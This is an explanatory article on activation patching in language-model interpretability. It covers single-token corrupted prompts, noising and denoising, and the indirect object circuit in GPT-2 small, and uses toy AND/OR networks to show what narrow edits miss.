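# Single-token corruption as a control in activation patching, and its limits

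## How activation patching works and what the corrupted prompt does

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and copies them into a second run on a different input. If the output of the second run changes, the copied activations have a causal influence on it. The technique is a standard tool for studying language models in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations.

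*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea behind activation patching to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the method in 2001, and Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to neurons and attention heads in language models in 2020. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, though these names don't always refer to exactly the same procedure.

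The second input is usually an altered copy of the first, and in many experiments the two differ by a single word or part of a word. The choice of alteration strongly affects which parts of the network the experiment can find.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and convert each token into a vector called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token position and updates layer by layer. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which take the residual stream as input and add their outputs back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all components up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues,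 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Because each component contributes separately to this sum, a researcher can exchange one contribution and leave the others alone.

Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and every earlier one. This gives a set of weights that add up to one. The head then mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights and copies a transformed version of the mixture to the current position. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say the head attends to that token. An MLP layer works on each position separately. At the last position, the model turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Researchers label a head by its layer and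 its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome".

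1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, for instance one MLP layer, with the value from the clean run. All later components then compute as usual from this altered state.

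If the patched run produces "Paris", the component evidently carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component of interest to find which ones matter.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. Noising involves no random noise, unlike the separate technique of Gaussian noising. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it, and they warn against treating the two as symmetric.

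A small hypothetical circuit shows why noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose component C gives the right output only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Denoising A alone then achieves nothing, because B still has its corrupted value, while noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising each in turn identifies both. If C needs only one of the two signals, noising A does no harm as long as B is intact, but denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising each in turn identifies both.

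The effect of patching a component also depends on its depth in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps, while denoising the head alone does not. Noising the neuron, the head or the embedding of either word disrupts the answer.

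### Measuring the effect

A model's output rarely switches completely from one answer to another, so the experiment needs a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer (here, "Paris" minus "Rome"). Zhang and Nanda normalise it as follows.

Normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For example, if the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one component raises it from −3 to 1, the normalised effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap between the two runs. The score is 0 if patching has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference. The score can also be negative. If patching lowered the logit difference to −4, the score would be −0.125, and the component's clean activation would be pushing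 the model away from "Paris".

Taking a difference filters out components that treat both answers alike. A head that raises the logits of all city names, for example, raises "Paris" and "Rome" together and leaves the difference unchanged. But the difference can also rise when a patch restores nothing about Paris. The corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output will lower the logit for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda, who otherwise trust this metric the most, recommend also checking the two answers individually.

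### The corrupted prompt as part of the score

The same quantity can be written as an indirect effect, the term in mediation analysis for the part of an effect that passes through a given intermediate variable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component e, in slightly simplified notation, as

S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) − Y(x, M_e(x))

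Here x is the clean prompt and x' the corrupted one. M_e(x') is the activation of component e when the model processes x', and Y(x, m) is the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the model processes x with that component fixed at the value m. The second term is therefore the output measure on the ordinary clean run, and the formula describes noising. If the clean logit difference is 5 and noising the component lowers it to 2, the score is −3. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the other order and would report +3 for the same experiment, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret the sign of its scores.

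More importantly, S depends on x', so a component has an importance score only relative to a pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore call the estimated importance "not a fixed property of the component". Averaging over many pairs gives a steadier score, but that score still depends on how the pairs were constructed.

Heimersheim and Nanda alter the Colosseum prompt in three ways, each of which locates different parts of the model, even though the model and the clean fact stay the same. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark. Translating the prompt into Italian locates the parts that register the language, but it may miss the parts that recall the fact, because those could be the same in both languages. Changing "city" to "country" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" locates the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the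 model retrieves.

The corrupted activation M_e(x') serves as a baseline, the value that replaces a component's normal activation. Researchers also use zero or an average activation over many prompts as baselines. The advantage of a single corrupted prompt is that one can see, at least on the surface, what information the replacement changes.

### Changing a single token

A single-token corruption is a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in exactly one token. The Eiffel Tower example is not one, because it swaps a whole name that spans more than one token. It belongs to the broader category of token replacement, in which the researcher swaps key tokens for comparable ones and keeps the prompt the same length. Zhang and Nanda's experiments include several single-token edits. In one, the clean prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should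 continue with a number above 45. The edit replaces 45 with 01, so nearly any two-digit ending gives a later year. In another, the model has to complete a Python function's documentation with the name of the next argument, and the edit replaces that name in the function's first line with a random word.

Researchers prefer such edits for practical reasons. Patching copies an activation from a position in one run to the same position in the other, which only makes sense if the two prompts line up token by token. An edit that keeps the grammar intact also yields a prompt similar to those the model normally handles. Zhang and Nanda consider this essential, because activations from unnatural inputs can disrupt later components in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. If the altered prompt has a definite answer of its own, that answer serves as the wrong option in the logit difference.

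The main advantage of changing a single token, however, is experimental control, because the researcher varies one factor and holds the rest constant. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, M_e(x') equals M_e(x) and its score is zero, however much the model relies on it. Components that respond only to the language of the prompt, or to the fact that it is a statement about a location, therefore score zero when the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Attention heads in these models draw only on the current and earlier positions, so every activation before the edited token is identical in the two runs, and patching it can have no effect.

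Replacing a single token keeps the rest of the prompt's text constant, but it may change more than one thing inside the model, because one token can carry several pieces of information.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on this question comes from one task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Researchers label the indirect object, Mary, as IO and the two occurrences of the subject, John, as S1 and S2. An obvious single-token corruption is to replace S2 with the other name, which gives "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to" and changes the correct answer to "John".

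Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model's logit for IO, the right name, was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for S, the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token and the templates vary in controlled ways. It reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, presumably lower because any next word other than the right name counts as an error, not just the other name.

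Wang and colleagues were looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. They found 26 attention heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Five of the classes matter most for experiments with corrupted prompts.

| Head class | Active at | Attends to | Function |
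|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | S2 | S1 | Signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | S2 | The token after S1 | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Last token | S2 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover heads | Last token | IO | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | Last token | IO | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

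The induction heads depend on a sixth class, the previous token heads, which copy information about the subject to the token after S1. The S-inhibition heads pass on one signal about which name is repeated and another about where that name first appeared. Both signals affect the name movers, but the position signal has the stronger effect. A one-token edit at S2 can therefore disturb both signals at once, and which heads a patching experiment finds depends on which names the researcher changes.

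The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. The three heads in this class (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) put an average attention weight of 0.59 on IO. A separate test showed that they copy names in general, with the name at their input among their top five output tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. But when Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the seventh class, the backup name movers, took over. This is a real case where either of two components is enough, so noising alone will understate the importance of both. The account covers only attention heads. Disabling any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the model unable to do the task.

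The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, so that its mistakes incur less loss during training. Whether an experiment detects these heads depends on the measure. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2 with IO, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability cannot fall below zero, no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. The logit difference has no such floor, and Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used it to measure the same patching runs.

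## What a one-token change can and cannot reveal

Suppose a researcher edits one token, patches component e into the corrupted run and finds that the behaviour returns. It is tempting to conclude that e is the mechanism behind the behaviour. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The edit changes only the property that the researcher has in mind, even though one token can carry several.
2. Nothing that the edit leaves fixed belongs to the claimed mechanism.
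3. The model processes the corrupted and patched runs normally, although patching can create combinations of activations that no real prompt would produce.
4. The effect of e reaches the output by the claimed route and not through some other component.
5. The result holds for other pairs of prompts.

Holding more constant between the two prompts improves experimental control, but the comparison then covers less of the model. It also becomes harder to satisfy the premise about what stays fixed.

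### Why a constant component scores zero

The formula for the patching score gives exactly zero for any component with the same activation on both prompts. This is true for both noising and denoising, no matter how much later components rely on that component.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two prompts. The model completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" with "America". These prompts differ by a whole name, but the same reasoning applies to a single-token change. Patching between them locates components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It misses components that encode that the answer should be a country, or that the sentence concerns a political leader, because these behave the same way in both runs.

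Such components can still be essential. For example, without a head that raises the logits of all country names equally, the model might continue with "the". Patching would miss this head because it acts the same way on both prompts and doesn't affect the logit difference. Another component might detect the word "leader" and cause later layers to retrieve the country a person governs instead of, say, the person's profession. Disabling it would eliminate the logit difference, since the model would retrieve neither country, but its patching score is zero because "leader" appears in both prompts. To find it, a researcher would have to disable it or change the word "leader".

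In a real transformer, most activations at the edited token and after it change at least slightly. Shared components therefore tend to get small scores at those positions instead of exact zeros, and to fall below the researcher's threshold.

The rule also applies only when one component is patched at a time. Some components have the same activation on both prompts but would change if an earlier component broke. Patching both together holds the later component at its usual value and stops it from reacting, which can alter the output.

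### Two tokens and two components

A toy network shows how much a one-token edit can fail to reveal. Component A is 1 if the first token is correct and 0 otherwise, and component B does the same for the second token. The output represents the logit difference. In one version, the output is 4 × (A AND B), which is 4 only if both components are 1. In the other, it is 4 × (A OR B), which is 4 if at least one component is 1. Both versions output 4 on the clean prompt.

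| Rule | Corrupted tokens | Output of corrupted run | Noising A | Noising B | Denoising A | Denoising B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | First only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AND | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | First only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OR | Both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Noising detects a component when the output falls below 4, and denoising detects one when the output rises above that of the corrupted run.

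In the AND version with only the first token corrupted, noising A lowers the output to 0, and denoising A brings it back to 4. Patching B has no effect in either direction, because B reads a token that the researcher did not edit. The normalised effect of denoising A is (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1, the maximum score, even though A is only half of the mechanism. Running both patching directions therefore doesn't reveal that B is missing. If both tokens are corrupted, noising reveals B but denoising does not, because denoising one component leaves the other at 0.

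In the OR version, corrupting the first token leaves the output at 4, because B is enough. Patching then has nothing to restore, so the normalised effect is (4 − 4) / (4 − 4), which is undefined. In practice, a researcher would probably discard the edit as ineffective. The output falls to 0 only when both tokens are corrupted. Denoising then finds both A and B, because restoring either one is enough, but noising finds neither, because the other keeps the output at 4. A one-token edit can fail in this way whenever a prompt gives the same information twice. In "The Eiffel Tower in Paris is in the city of", a model could take its answer from the landmark or from the word "Paris", so replacing only one of them may leave the answer unchanged.

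Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same verdicts on noising and denoising, but they assume a corruption that alters both A and B. (Their paragraph on the OR case twice has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

Components can also add their contributions, an arrangement that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call an ADDER gate in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. If the toy output were 2A + 2B and both tokens were corrupted, patching in either direction would reveal both components. Corrupting only the first token would lower the output from 4 to 2. B would again score zero, and A would get a normalised effect of (4 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 1, although it supplies only half of the clean output. The normalised effect measures a share of the gap between the two prompts' outputs, and that gap can be much smaller than the clean output.

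The number of edited tokens matters less than whether each component responds to the edit. If A and B both depend on the first token, a one-token edit changes both, and noising detects both parts of the AND. Chen and colleagues could therefore look for all three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small by editing one word or number, such as "girls" to "girl" or "1517" to "1501". They classified a connection as AND if only noising detected it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did.

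To check this classification on the indirect object task, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. On this evidence, noising mostly misses duplicates, and denoising mostly misses distinct steps that depend on each other. But a component that is constant across the two prompts usually appears in neither search, so the classification cannot recover B when B reads an unedited token.

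### One edit at a time

A natural remedy is to edit each token in turn. The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows how this helps. In this circuit, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Besides replacing both words at random, Heimersheim and Nanda, who describe the circuit, suggest two narrower corruptions, "X Peace" and "Nobel Y", where X and Y are random words.

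| Denoised activation | Both words replaced | "X Peace" | "Nobel Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | No effect | Restores "Prize" | No effect |
| Early head | No effect | Restores "Prize" | No effect |
| Embedding of "Peace" | No effect | No effect | Restores "Prize" |
| Later neuron | Restores "Prize" | Restores "Prize" | Restores "Prize" |

With "X Peace", denoising the head is enough because "Peace" is already in the prompt. With "Nobel Y", the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Either edit alone would miss part of the circuit, but together they show that the head depends on the first word and the neuron depends on both words.

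Editing tokens one at a time can therefore uncover an AND structure if the researcher tries enough of them, but it fails for OR. In the toy network, the output stays at 4 whether the researcher corrupts the first token or the second, so neither token appears to matter. To uncover the OR, the researcher has to corrupt both at once, which requires knowing or guessing which tokens duplicate each other. A 15-token prompt has 15 single tokens to edit, but 105 pairs and 455 triples. Corrupting all the relevant tokens together avoids this search but gives up much of the control that made the one-token edit attractive.

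### Redundant and backup components

Components can duplicate each other even when they all read the same token. Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient on its own, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies this definition to neural networks. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered even if one of them had not thrown, so a test that removes one cause at a time identifies neither throw as a cause.

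Mueller argues that patching single components has the same weakness. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both drive a component that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron alone may drive the component almost as strongly as both together, so each will look unimportant. Questions from other domains could separate their effects.

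Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strict overdetermination of this kind in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component leaves some trace. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come closer to strict overdetermination, but their test does not distinguish a pair of components that are both active from a pair in which one takes over only when the other fails.

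Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect and a backup would have taken over if it had failed, as when one rock shatters a bottle that a second would have shattered if the first had missed. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are an example, since disabling one of them has little effect while the name mover heads are active.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how hard such backups are to find. It ranked 141 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, leaving out the three name movers, and tested how well the ranking picked out eight documented backup heads. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. Ranking the heads by the effect of disabling each one in the intact model gave 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the name movers were removed gave 0.94, but this method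 requires the researcher to find the name movers first.

### How much later components compensate

Heimersheim and Nanda consider compensation a manageable problem. They argue that if a component adds X to the right answer's logit and its backup restores 0.7X, the remaining 0.3X is usually large enough to notice.

The figure of 0.7 comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), who measured compensation by whole layers rather than by a single backup head in *The Hydra Effect*. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, they replaced the output of an attention or MLP layer on 1,209 factual prompts with its output on other prompts. They then recorded how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers that normally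 lower this logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this is not a constant rate. They replaced the output of single heads, in several families of models, while the models processed ordinary text. They defined the compensation, or self-repair, as

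Self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is the part of a head's contribution that reaches the logit without passing through later components. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 60 per cent of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda write that their data "immediately falsified" the idea that self-repair is a uniform 70 per cent of the direct effect for late heads. Self-repair varied between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

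Some of this compensation comes from a rescaling step rather than from any attention head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a strong contribution tends to shrink the stream, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with some reservations about the measurement, that this rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

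Compensation can also occur without any component taking over. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, just as it would if a backup had repaired 70 per cent of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair in general reflects this kind of opposition, which is already present when the model runs undisturbed. On the indirect object task, all seven heads that fit the paper's quantitative rule oppose other components in this way.

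Similar opposition is widespread in newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, layers tended to write vectors that partly reversed the previous layer's output, and the strength of the reversal depended on how much the previous layer had contributed. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so measurements of compensation in GPT-2 small may be a poor guide to newer models.

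If a component's effects cancelled completely, patching would not reveal the component. Mueller compares this to a hiker who survives a falling boulder by ducking. The boulder made the hiker duck, but it had no net effect on the hiker's survival, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never fallen. Similarly, a component can strongly affect an intermediate step but have almost no net effect on the output.

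One remedy is to measure the intermediate step instead. Mueller did this for Pythia-70M, a small model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier work had found an internal feature that promotes the next number, but not what activates it. Using that feature's activation as the output measure, Mueller found features earlier in the model that respond to individual numbers and to increasing sequences.

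It is unclear how much this compensation distorts a one-token experiment. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda took their replacement activations from entirely different prompts. A one-token edit changes much less and might trigger less compensation, but neither study measured that. Rushing and Nanda point out that a circuit search only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. Because a few components have far larger effects than the rest, partial compensation will seldom hide an important one, though it can change the decision in borderline cases.

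### What a narrow contrast is good for

A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest constant, so a researcher can attribute the result to that change but cannot measure the effects of the rest. A sentence about Angela Merkel engages components that handle English, grammar and word order, but listing them all would explain little about how the model gets from Merkel to Germany.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) uses a method that needs no corrupted prompt, because it estimates how much each component contributes to the residual stream on the original one. On the task of completing the end year of a war, the heads already known from patching were among the most important, but many other heads were important too. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that combined this method with patching, similarly notes that the method tends to find larger circuits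 and more generic components. Comparing the original prompt with a corrupted one therefore picks out relevant heads from a much larger set, but the remaining heads also contribute to the answer.

*Representation in large language models* defends patching on more general grounds. It argues that overlapping and redundant causes are a problem for every science that relies on interventions, including brain research that uses magnetic stimulation, and that all of them need suitable control conditions. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out patching for criticism, but it doesn't identify the components that a particular experiment has missed.

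The defence works for claims explicitly about the contrast, such as the claim that, on these prompts, a certain head carries information that distinguishes Merkel from Biden, and that this information affects the choice between "Germany" and "America". Components that respond the same way to both politicians are irrelevant to that claim, but they matter for the broader claim that this head is how the model names a politician's country, and a zero score doesn't justify excluding them.

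Mueller argues that the components a search misses are unlikely to be random, so accepting a few omissions to keep the search manageable can bias the results. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search will consistently miss those kinds. One-token edits have a similar bias because they always leave out what the two prompts share, and testing more pairs of the same type does not correct it.

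Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow edits for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit. To confirm a circuit, the researcher noises every component outside it and checks that the behaviour remains. The toy network shows why confirmation needs the wider range. Suppose the proposed circuit for the AND version consists of A alone. If the researcher noises B with the same one-token corruption, the output stays at 4 and the incomplete circuit passes. Noising B with both tokens corrupted lowers the output to 0, which shows that the circuit is missing B.

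In the OR version, A alone passes even the wider test, because A is sufficient. The researcher discovers the omission only by removing A and finding that the output is still 4. Chen and colleagues call this a test of completeness. Faithfulness, by contrast, is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, removing circuits they had built from both noising and denoising did more damage than removing same-sized circuits built from noising alone. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so checking faithfulness would not have revealed the difference.

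## How the choice of edited token changes the heads found

A patching result identifies a mechanism only if the edit changes just the property the researcher has in mind. The indirect object task is a good place to test whether an edit does this, because each prompt contains only three names and Wang and colleagues worked out in some detail what GPT-2 small does with them. In the clean prompt, where John gives a book to Mary, the names are John (S1), Mary (IO) and John (S2). The table lists seven ways to change the names without changing the rest of the sentence.

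| Edit | Resulting names | What changes | What stays fixed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace S2 with IO | John, Mary, Mary | Which name occurs twice, and where it first occurs | The first two names; the fact that a name occurs twice | John |
| Replace S2 with a third name | John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name occurs twice | The first two names | None |
| Replace IO with a third name | John, Alice, John | The name that is the answer | The repeated name and both its positions | Alice |
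| Replace S1 and IO with random names | Alice, Bob, John | The first two names; whether any name occurs twice | The last name | None |
| Swap the first two names | Mary, John, John | Where the repeated name first occurs | Which name occurs twice | Mary |
| Rename both people throughout | Alice, Bob, Alice | The names themselves | The pattern of repetition | Bob |
| Replace all three names (ABC) | Alice, Bob, Carol | The names; whether any name occurs twice | Only the rest of the sentence | None |

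The first three edits each change a single token. The last row describes what Wang and colleagues call ABC prompts, which use the same templates as the ordinary prompts but with three unrelated random names. An ABC prompt is normal English, but it has no single plausible recipient for the book. Wang and colleagues used these prompts to compute average activations, because an average over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. Other researchers have since used them as corrupted prompts.

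Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar list, in which one label is easy to misread. Their example of changing only the positions of the names is Mary, John, Mary. This exchanges the two names everywhere in the clean prompt, so the subject becomes Mary and the answer becomes John, while the repeated name still comes first. They correctly describe it as a test of which name is the indirect object, with its position held fixed. Swapping only the first two names, as in the table, instead changes their positions and keeps the answer the same.

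### Two edits of the same token

Replacing S2 with Mary or with Alice changes the same single token, but the two edits test for different things. If S2 becomes Mary, one name still occurs twice, so the model can follow its usual procedure of discarding the repeated name and answer "John". If S2 becomes Alice, no name occurs twice, so the procedure has nothing to discard.

Suppose a component detects that some name has occurred before, but not which name or where. The first edit, from John, Mary, John to John, Mary, Mary, leaves its activation unchanged, so its patching score is zero. The second edit removes the repetition, which changes the component's activation, so patching can find it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend the first edit for tracing the value and position of the indirect object, and the second for tracing what is specific to the task, such as the repetition.

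The model's answers confirm that repetition matters. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the logit difference was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop.

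The two edits also affect the output differently. Replacing S2 with IO reverses the right answer, so the logit difference should go from about 3.5 to about −3.5. Replacing it with a third name should leave little preference either way. Results from Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, fit this. He used the third-name edit on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B, after training each one further so that fewer connections carried the behaviour. When he gave all of those connections their activations from the corrupted prompt, median accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Accuracy here is how often the model ranks the right name above the subject, so guessing would give 0.50. An edit that reversed the answer should have pushed accuracy well below 0.50.

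Normalised scores from the two edits are therefore on different scales, and a head could look twice as important under the second edit even if patching it changes the logit difference by the same amount. For example, if patching a head into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 1.75, the normalised effect is 1.75 / 7 = 0.25 when the corrupted value is −3.5, but 1.75 / 3.5 = 0.5 when the corrupted value is 0.

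### Separating the name from its position

Even the edit that keeps a repeated name changes both the name to avoid (Mary instead of John) and the position where that name first occurs (second instead of first). The S-inhibition heads carry a signal about each, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal.

To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered prompts. Everything after those heads computed as usual. They combined three versions of the name signal (original, unrelated and inverted) with two versions of the position signal (original and inverted). The next table gives the resulting logit differences, with an example of each altered prompt in brackets. Each difference is the logit of the clean prompt's right name minus the logit of its wrong one.

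| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 (John, Mary, John) | −0.99 (Mary, John, John) |
| Unrelated | 2.45 (Alice, Bob, Alice) | −1.96 (Bob, Alice, Alice) |
| Inverted | 1.77 (Mary, John, Mary) | −3.16 (John, Mary, Mary) |

The two signals roughly add up. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54, 4.41 or 4.93, depending on the row, so its effect hardly depends on the name signal. Inverting the name signal lowers it by 1.78 in one column and 2.17 in the other. Halving the average of each set of differences gives the coefficients in the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted:

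Logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is inverted, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The average error is 7 per cent of the unpatched logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by about 0.3 on average, possibly because other parts of the model slightly favour the right name.

Replacing S2 with IO inverts both signals and lowers the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16. According to the formula, position accounts for about 70 per cent of that fall and the name for the rest. Most of the heads' influence therefore comes from where John was first mentioned, but a researcher who tried only this edit couldn't separate the two effects and might naturally conclude that the heads pass on the name "John".

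The top right cell is the most surprising. Its altered prompt (Mary, John, John) has the same right answer as the clean prompt, yet copying the S-inhibition heads' outputs from it makes the model rank the wrong name above the right one. These heads steer attention away from the second name, which is John in the altered prompt but Mary, the right answer, in the clean prompt. An ordinary search would probably never try this swap as a corruption, because the two prompts have about the same logit difference and the denominator of the normalised effect would be close to zero.

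The position signal seems to encode how far back the name first occurred, not its absolute position in the sentence. When Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They say that they don't have a complete account of either the position signal or the token signal.

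Wang and colleagues tested whether the position signal comes from the duplicate token heads and the induction heads by patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal. This caused at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. When the outputs came from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions, the figure was less than 8 per cent. An edit that renames both people throughout would therefore miss these heads almost entirely, even though they supply the stronger of the two signals.

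### How the edit changes the list of heads

Zhang and Nanda tested directly how much the edited token affects a search for important heads. In GPT-2 small, they copied each head's clean output into a corrupted run, at all token positions at once, and averaged the effect over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. In one experiment they replaced S2 with IO. In the other they replaced S1 and IO with random names and left S2 alone. These are the detections with the logit difference as the measure:

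| Head class | S2 replaced with IO | S1 and IO replaced with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.9 (1 of 3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (3 of 3) |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 (2 of 2) | 10.7, 11.10 (2 of 2) |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 (3 of 4) | None |
| Induction heads | 5.5 (1 of 2) | None |
| Duplicate token heads | None | None |

Both experiments detected only heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had described. But the first detected only one of the three heads that write the answer, and the second detected none of the S-inhibition heads.

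Zhang and Nanda explain the difference by the information each edit traces. Replacing S2 with IO traces the identity or position of the indirect object, while replacing S1 and IO shows where the model processes the names, because their positions stay fixed. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Since S2 is still John, the second edit also removes the repetition of John, which the S-inhibition heads depend on. One might therefore expect the second experiment to detect these heads.

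The S-inhibition heads are probably missed because of the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda used denoising, so they patched each head's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt, where the names are Alice, Bob and John. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A name mover's clean output already contains "Mary", so it raises this measure directly. An S-inhibition head's clean output only redirects the attention of later heads. Here it steers the name movers towards the second name, which is now Bob. This raises the logit of "Bob", which isn't part of the measure, so the measure stays about the same. At most, the signal to avoid John might lower the logit of "John" a little.

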